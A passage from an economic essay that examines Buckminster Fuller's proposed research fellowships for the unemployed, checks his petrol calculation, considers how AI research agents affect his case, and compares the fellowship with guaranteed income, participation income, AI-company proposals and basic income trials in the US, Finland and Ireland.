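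The odds may also worsen during a fellow's lifetime. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) divided the growth rate of various technologies by the number of researchers working on them. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, and research productivity across the American economy had halved about every 13 years. If fellows followed the same trend, their output would fall to an eighth in 39 years, about the length of one fellowship. A supporter could fairly reply that if ideas are getting harder to find, society needs more people looking for them. A 1 per cent improvement is also worth more in a larger economy.

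### The petrol calculation

Fuller based the petrol savings in *Critical Path* on the work of François de Chardenedes, an oil geologist from Denver. He had asked de Chardenedes to describe how nature makes petroleum, from sunlight falling on plants and algae to burial under great heat and pressure. De Chardenedes spent a year on this, then calculated what that heat and pressure would cost at household electricity rates for as long as the process had needed them. The result was well over a million dollars a gallon. At that price, a commuter who used four gallons a day burned $4 million worth of petrol daily, ten times the $400,000 fellowship.

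Fuller's totals imply too many people. He says that Americans in useless jobs waste $350 trillion a day, which at $4 million each implies 87.5 million people. But about 99 million Americans had jobs in 1980, and he considered 60 per cent of those jobs useless, which is about 60 million. His figure for the other countries where people drive to work is $19 quadrillion a day, which would require 4.75 billion commuters, more than the world's population at the time.

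The argument would still fail with corrected totals, because nobody pays or receives the million dollars. An American driver in 1980 paid about $1.20 a gallon, so staying at home saved him about $5 a day, or $1,200 a year, and nobody else gained $4 million. The free hours and cleaner air are also real benefits, but the money saved would cover only a small part of even a modest stipend.

The million-dollar price is also a poor measure of what a gallon is worth. A gallon of petrol holds about 34 kilowatt-hours of energy, which a household in 1980 could have bought as electricity for less than two dollars. The rest of the price comes from charging for underground heat over millions of years, and nobody who needed fuel would make it that way. In the same book, Fuller recommends alcohol made from plants. If alcohol can replace petrol, the cost of making alcohol is a far better guide to the value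 of a lost gallon.

Fuller was right, though, that the pump price did not account for depletion. In 1969 he had compared fossil fuel to a car's battery, which is meant to start the engine, not to drive the car. Drivers paid for finding, pumping and refining the oil, plus whatever its owners could charge, but they did not compensate later generations for using it up. A government could tax depletion and spend the revenue on fellowships, but the tax would raise less as the fellowships kept more commuters at home.

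### AI as a researcher

Fuller assigned research to people and production to machines, writing that "humans alone can foresee, integrate, and anticipate the new tasks" for automated industry. By late 2026 this was no longer true of much research work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its AI agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The results were uneven, with agents succeeding at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

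*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, on 20 November 2026. He found it with the company's model, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but he says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The proof would count as a breakthrough by any ordinary standard, but perhaps not by Fuller's, because nobody yet knows whether it will pay for anything.

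However, humans had chosen that problem, and Fuller's premise holds up better for choosing problems than for solving them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (November 2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two reached a contractor's level in analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the important findings.

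These results could support Fuller's case. A fellow with a good question and no training can now use AI for help with mathematics, programming and the literature, help that once required a university department. If that makes successful fellows more common, N falls, and so does the gain that each breakthrough must bring. But this help is expensive in frontier research. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, so a fellow using it at that rate would spend a $30,000 annual stipend in less than three weeks.

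The same results can also weaken Fuller's case. A company that wants more research can run more agents, and may gain little from adding a person, particularly an untrained one. More of the fellows' discoveries would be ones that machines were about to make anyway, so the fellowships would add less. For now, the weaknesses Epoch AI found leave room for people who are good at choosing questions. But OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months, and a fellowship that began in 2026 would run for decades. If machines end up making most of the breakthroughs, a country may find it easier to afford Fuller's fellowships, but less of the money will come from the fellows' own discoveries.

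## How the fellowship compares with basic income and other post-work proposals

Fuller counted on breakthroughs by recipients to pay for the fellowships. Most other advocates of a post-work society, in which few people live by wages, have asked less of recipients. They argue that machines will produce enough to support everyone and that the difficulty is sharing it.

### Incomes paid out of abundance

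The economist Robert Theobald argued for a guaranteed living for everyone in 1963, in an essay that filled a magazine issue and became the book *Free Men and Free Markets*. According to The Nation's *This Week in 'Nation' History*, he thought economics had always dealt with scarcity and now had to deal with abundance. He expected the rich to take all the gains unless everyone was guaranteed a living. He had no faith in retraining or unemployment insurance, because he believed no rate of growth could stop unemployment from rising. In *Cybernation and Human Rights* (1964), he described factories in which a few people at computers would run machines that could almost repair themselves.

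Theobald's guarantee is an income floor in his book, although The Nation describes it as an allotment to all citizens. The government would top up anyone with less than $1,000 a year for an adult or $600 for a child. A family of four would have been guaranteed $3,200, close to what officials later calculated as the poverty line for that year. The proposal is therefore a guaranteed income rather than a basic income, which goes to everyone whatever they earn. Theobald added a separate scheme to keep up the incomes of middle-income people who lost their jobs to machines, which he needed because $1,000 a year would hardly persuade a skilled printer to stop resisting the computer.

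Theobald also signed *The Triple Revolution*, in which the Ad Hoc Committee asked for an "adequate income as a matter of right" for every individual and family. The committee justified this by saying, "Wealth produced by machines rather than by men is still wealth." It set no amount for the income, but proposed revising the tax system, with more use of an excess profits tax, to share the costs of the transition.

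The committee also wanted more research, but in the form of jobs. It estimated that a large education programme could create tens of thousands of jobs in fields such as teaching and research and development, mostly for younger people. Theobald and James Boggs, a car worker, dissented from this part of the memorandum because they expected machines to fill the new conventional jobs too. The committee also wanted unions to organise the unemployed and bargain for them, which would have given Fuller's fellows some of the bargaining power they lacked. Fuller wanted automation to proceed as fast as possible, whereas the committee would have let the government use its licensing powers to control the pace.

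Theobald's argument from abundance avoids Fuller's guess about the odds of a breakthrough, but it depends on a forecast that unemployment would rise. American unemployment instead fell from 5.7 per cent in 1963 to 3.5 per cent in 1969. This weakens his case for urgency more than his case for an income floor, which a rich country could have paid for out of ordinary taxes without unlimited abundance.

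### Wilson's reward for automating one's own job

In his essay *The RICH Economy* (about 1980), the novelist Robert Anton Wilson called unemployment the healthy condition of an advanced society. He thought unions, companies and government had all tacitly agreed to hold automation back, whereas Fuller had mainly blamed organised labour.

Wilson's plan, developed with the inventor L. Wayne Benner, begins with a reward of $100,000 for any worker who designs a machine to replace himself and everyone else in the same job. A guaranteed income would then support the people the machines displaced. This income would rise by perhaps 5 per cent a year for ten years, then faster, until it matched a national dividend, an equal share of the country's output for every citizen. Wilson also wanted heavy spending on adult education, partly because he expected that people with nothing to do would get bored.

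Wilson's reward would be paid only for a machine that exists, which avoids a weakness of Fuller's fellowship, that it pays everyone in advance in the hope of a discovery. A machine that replaced seven people earning $15,000 each would save $105,000 a year, more than the $100,000 reward, before the expense of building it. Wilson also asks people to invent in the field they already know, which suits a typesetter better than a general invitation to do research. But the inventor's workmates would get only the minimum, and a union that kept computers out of the print shop would probably object just as much to a member designing one.

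Wilson's case for the dividend is much weaker. He says it cannot cause inflation as long as the payments add up to no more than the gross national product. But wages, profits and other incomes already add up to roughly that amount, so adding a dividend of the same size would double the income available to buy the same goods. His timetable is also slow. He puts the dividend at five times a welfare payment or more, and an income that started at the welfare level and grew by 5 per cent a year would take 33 years to reach five times that level.

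Wilson attributes the national dividend to the engineer C. H. Douglas and says that Fuller and the poet Ezra Pound revived it with modifications. He cites no text of Fuller's, and Fuller's accounts of his own plans do not support the claim. The 1961, 1969 and 1981 versions do not make citizens shareholders or tie the payment to national output. Fuller did say that wealth belonged to everybody, which could support a dividend, but he argued for fellowships instead. Wilson is more reliable when he borrows Fuller's question about the interests people gave up to earn a living.

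### Participation income and the demand for full automation

The proposal closest in form to the fellowship is the participation income, which the British economist Anthony Atkinson set out in "The Case for a Participation Income" (1996). It would be paid to everyone who takes part in society in some useful way. Employees would qualify, as would carers, students on approved courses, people doing approved voluntary work, and unemployed people available for a job. So would people too old, ill or disabled to work. Atkinson wanted to reduce means-testing, and he believed voters would reject a payment with no conditions.

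Fuller and Atkinson would both pay people for activities that no employer pays for, but Atkinson needs a list of approved activities, which probably wouldn't include fishing. Jurgen De Wispelaere and Lindsay Stirton pointed out a practical problem with this in "The Public Administration Case against Participation Income" (2007). Officials would have to check whether millions of people were really caring for a relative or helping at a club. Checking properly would be expensive and intrusive, but without proper checks the condition would mean little. Fuller avoids this problem by having no condition to check after the award, but he also gives up the political advantage that Atkinson hoped to gain.

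In *Inventing the Future* (2015), Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams share Fuller's enthusiasm for machines. They call for full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income and an end to the work ethic. The income must be enough to live on, go to everyone and supplement existing public services. They would pay for it by raising taxes, reducing tax evasion and cutting military and other spending.

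Fuller offered workers security so that they would stop obstructing employers, whereas Srnicek and Williams want the income to give workers more power to resist employers. People who could afford to refuse bad jobs would force employers to raise pay or automate the work, and strikers would not run out of money. Fuller's fellowship is less useful for that purpose because it requires recipients to be unemployed. A worker on strike still has a job and so probably would not qualify.

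### What the leaders of AI companies propose

By 2026 the heads of several AI companies were making similar proposals. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that lasting job losses would probably require long-term income support for "a significant fraction of the labor force". He suggested that taxes on the relevant companies, or a higher capital gains tax, could finance a basic income, and mentioned capital accounts for everyone as another possibility, but he did not give an amount. He treated the need for purpose as a separate and more important matter that policy cannot settle directly, whereas Fuller had tried to provide both income and purpose with a single payment.

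Anthropic's (2026) framework, published alongside the essay, is more specific about moderate disruption than about the extreme case. At around 10 per cent unemployment, it recommends monthly payments to displaced workers who have used up their unemployment insurance and to new entrants who cannot find work. People who take jobs in understaffed fields, such as teaching, elder care or ecosystem restoration, would get more. This is close to Atkinson's idea, except that the work earns a bonus and is not a condition of payment. For unemployment beyond any historical peak, the company lists basic income and public wealth funds as candidates but says it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies.

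In a January essay quoted by Fortune (2026), Amodei had also suggested that very rich companies might keep paying their human employees in the long term, even after those employees stopped adding economic value in the ordinary sense. Fuller proposed much the same thing in 1981 for people whose jobs he considered useless.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has moved away from cash. He once suggested "universal basic compute", in which everybody would own a share of a future AI model's computing power. People could use their share, resell it or donate it to cancer research, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*. In 2026 he said that he no longer believed in basic income as much as he once had, and that he preferred "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else" (quoted in Nicolle Weeks's newsletter).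 In April, OpenAI published a policy paper proposing a national wealth fund, partly seeded by AI companies, and taxes on automated labour (The Next Web, 2026).

In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that Altman was floating a stake of 5 per cent of each leading AI company's equity. At the valuation given in *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026), 5 per cent of Anthropic would be worth about $48 billion, or $140 for each American. If the fund paid out 4 per cent a year, each person would receive less than $6. Ten companies of that size would bring the payment to about $57, so the plan can replace wages only if AI companies become many times more valuable than they are.

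Elon Musk's proposal is the most generous and the least explained. In April 2026 he called for "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" (The Washington Times, 2026). He argued that this would not cause inflation, because AI and robots would increase the supply of goods by much more than the cheques increased the supply of money. This argument is sounder than Wilson's, provided that the extra goods arrive before the cheques and include the things people need most. Some of those things, such as land in city centres, cannot be made by robots. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes Musk as expecting work to become optional within 20 years, and perhaps within 10 or 15. At the White House in September, however, he said that AI would transform jobs, not destroy them, according to *Elon Musk* (Hilotin, 2026), in which case fewer people would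 need the cheques.

None of the three expects the recipients to discover anything. Altman comes closest with his example of donating computing power to cancer research, but somebody other than the donor does the research. Amodei expects the discoveries to come from AI, which he describes as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

| Proposal | Who is paid | Condition | Amount | Source of money | Purpose |
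|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller, 1969 | The unemployed | Having no job | Not stated | Not stated; breakthroughs repay it | Research, development or thinking |
| Theobald, 1963 | People below a floor | Low income | $1,000 per adult, $600 per child a year | Federal government | Sharing abundance |
| Ad Hoc Committee, 1964 | Everyone | None | "Adequate" | Tax reform, including excess profits | Replacing the link between jobs and income |
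| Wilson, about 1980 | Every citizen, in the end | None | A middle-class living | National output | Ending wage labour |
| Atkinson, 1996 | Nearly everyone | Useful activity, with exemptions | Partial income | Taxes | Less means-testing |
| Srnicek and Williams, 2015 | Everyone | None | Enough to live on | Taxes and spending cuts | Freedom to refuse work |
| Amodei, 2026 | Much of the workforce | Large, lasting job losses | Not stated | Taxes on companies or capital gains | Income support |
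| Altman, 2026 | Every citizen | None stated | Depends on AI's value | Stakes in AI companies or computing power | Shared ownership |
| Musk, 2026 | Everyone | None stated | "High" | Federal cheques | Supporting people displaced by AI |

### What people do with secure money

Several governments and researchers have given people a regular income for a few years and studied what they did. OpenResearch, a non-profit organisation that Altman helped fund, paid 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020. A comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. All participants were aged 21 to 40 and had low household incomes.

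In "The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income" (2024), Vivalt, Rhodes, Bartik and colleagues found that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to have a job or be looking for one. Excluding the payments, recipients' incomes were about $1,500 a year lower than the comparison group's, a difference equal to an eighth of the payments. Recipients spent the largest part of the time they gained on leisure. The researchers found no significant effect on education overall, though younger recipients may have studied more. Recipients were more interested in starting a business, but the number who did so did not clearly increase.

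Fuller would not have minded the leisure, since he expected fellows to go fishing first. The results are still discouraging for his hope that free time would lead to invention. But the test was limited, because $12,000 a year is too little for most people to live on, few recipients were free all week, and they knew the money would stop after three years. With a lifelong income, more people might give up work, and some might also begin long training that three years of payments could not support.

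In 2017 and 2018, Finland tested a basic income on unemployed people, the group Fuller had in mind. It paid 2,000 of them, chosen at random, €560 a month, which they kept if they found work. Recipients reported better wellbeing than a comparison group and worked about six days more in the year from November 2017, although a change in the benefit rules during the trial makes the cause of the extra work uncertain. This is some evidence against the fear that a secure income makes unemployed people lose all interest in work. But €560 was roughly the ordinary unemployment benefit, and recipients had a strong reason to add a wage to it.

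Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts looks more like a fellowship. From 2022 it paid €325 a week to 2,000 artists and other creative workers, whom the government chose by lottery from more than 8,000 eligible applicants. The government later extended the three-year pilot to February 2026. Applicants had to show that they worked in the arts, but after that nobody judged what they produced. Compared with a similar group who didn't receive the payment, recipients spent more time on their art, earned over €500 a month more from it, and earned about €280 a month less from other work.

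A cost-benefit study by the consultancy Alma Economics estimated that society gained €1.39 for every euro of public money. Most of the gain was a monetary value the consultants placed on the artists' improved wellbeing. Improved wellbeing may be a good reason to pay artists, but a treasury cannot collect that value as revenue, so the figure does not meet Fuller's condition that the scheme repay its cost. In February 2026 the government announced a permanent successor, again with 2,000 places at €325 a week for three years at a time.

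The Irish recipients already knew what they wanted to do with their time and had often been doing it for years between other jobs, so the money gave them more hours for it. A displaced typesetter might also have a neglected vocation, as Fuller supposed, but the Irish pilot excluded anyone who could not show that they had one.

These trials were also far too small to test the odds of a breakthrough. If Fuller was right that one fellow in 100,000 would make a breakthrough, and fellowships lasted 40 years, there would be one breakthrough for every 4 million years of paid time. The American, Finnish and Irish trials together paid for about 14,000 years, so the chance that any of their recipients would have made a breakthrough was about 1 in 300.

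### Being needed

Joanna Bryson, who teaches AI governance at the Hertie School in Berlin, raises an objection to basic income that a trial of a few years could not settle. In *Basic Income Is Posthumanist*, Bryson (2025) argues that employment gives people security because others depend on them. An employer who needs a worker's skill has a reason to care whether that worker is well. She argues that people who live on a payment and take no part in the recognised economy become expendable, "at least in the eyes of tyrants", and that a government short of money can simply stop paying them. She would prefer higher minimum wages and better employment conditions.

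Bryson also suggests that the technologists who promote basic income think most people's efforts are worthless. That is a guess about their motives, and it does not fit Fuller, who thought school and work had smothered abilities that nearly everyone was born with. Her point about dependence holds whatever their motives are. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, since they live largely on transfers that few democratic governments dare to cut. But pensioners vote in large numbers and can say that they paid in during their working lives, while a 25-year-old fellow who had never had a job could claim support only as a citizen.

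The fellowship answers Bryson slightly better than plain cash does, because recipients would know that society hopes for something from them, and some would do work that other people came to rely on. Nobody can know in advance which fellow will make the breakthrough, so a government that believed Fuller would have a reason to keep all of them, though a weak one. Fuller estimated that one fellow in 100,000 would make a discovery that supports the rest, so a government short of money could drop half the fellows and still have half the chance of a breakthrough. If machines begin to make most of the discoveries, even that reason disappears. Atkinson's carers and Anthropic's better-paid teachers are in a stronger position, because particular people would miss them immediately.

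If nobody reviews what fellows do, the fellowship amounts to a basic income for the unemployed with a more flattering name. Fuller could strengthen the fellows' position by asking them for results, but a reviewer who could stop the money would in effect be their employer, and they would again have to earn the right to live.

Recent fellowships in the AI industry have mostly been for people chosen to do particular work. Anthropic's Claude Corps will place 1,000 fellows with non-profit organisations for a year, on a salary of $85,000, to help them use the company's AI. Applicants need no degree, The Next Web reported, but they may have no more than two years of full-time work experience, which excludes most people displaced by automation. When OpenAI announced its policy paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), it also offered fellowships and grants of up to $100,000 for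 work that builds on the company's policy ideas.

A program can fall between a job and an unreviewed income by selecting people at the start and leaving them alone afterwards. The MacArthur Fellowship pays $800,000 over five years and requires no reports, but the foundation selects people who have already shown exceptional talent. The Irish scheme checked that applicants were artists, then chose among them by lottery. Fuller's criterion was unemployment, which means that someone has time for research but not that they want to do it. This criterion could also discourage fellows from taking a job unless they could keep the money, as the Finnish recipients could and as a basic income would allow.
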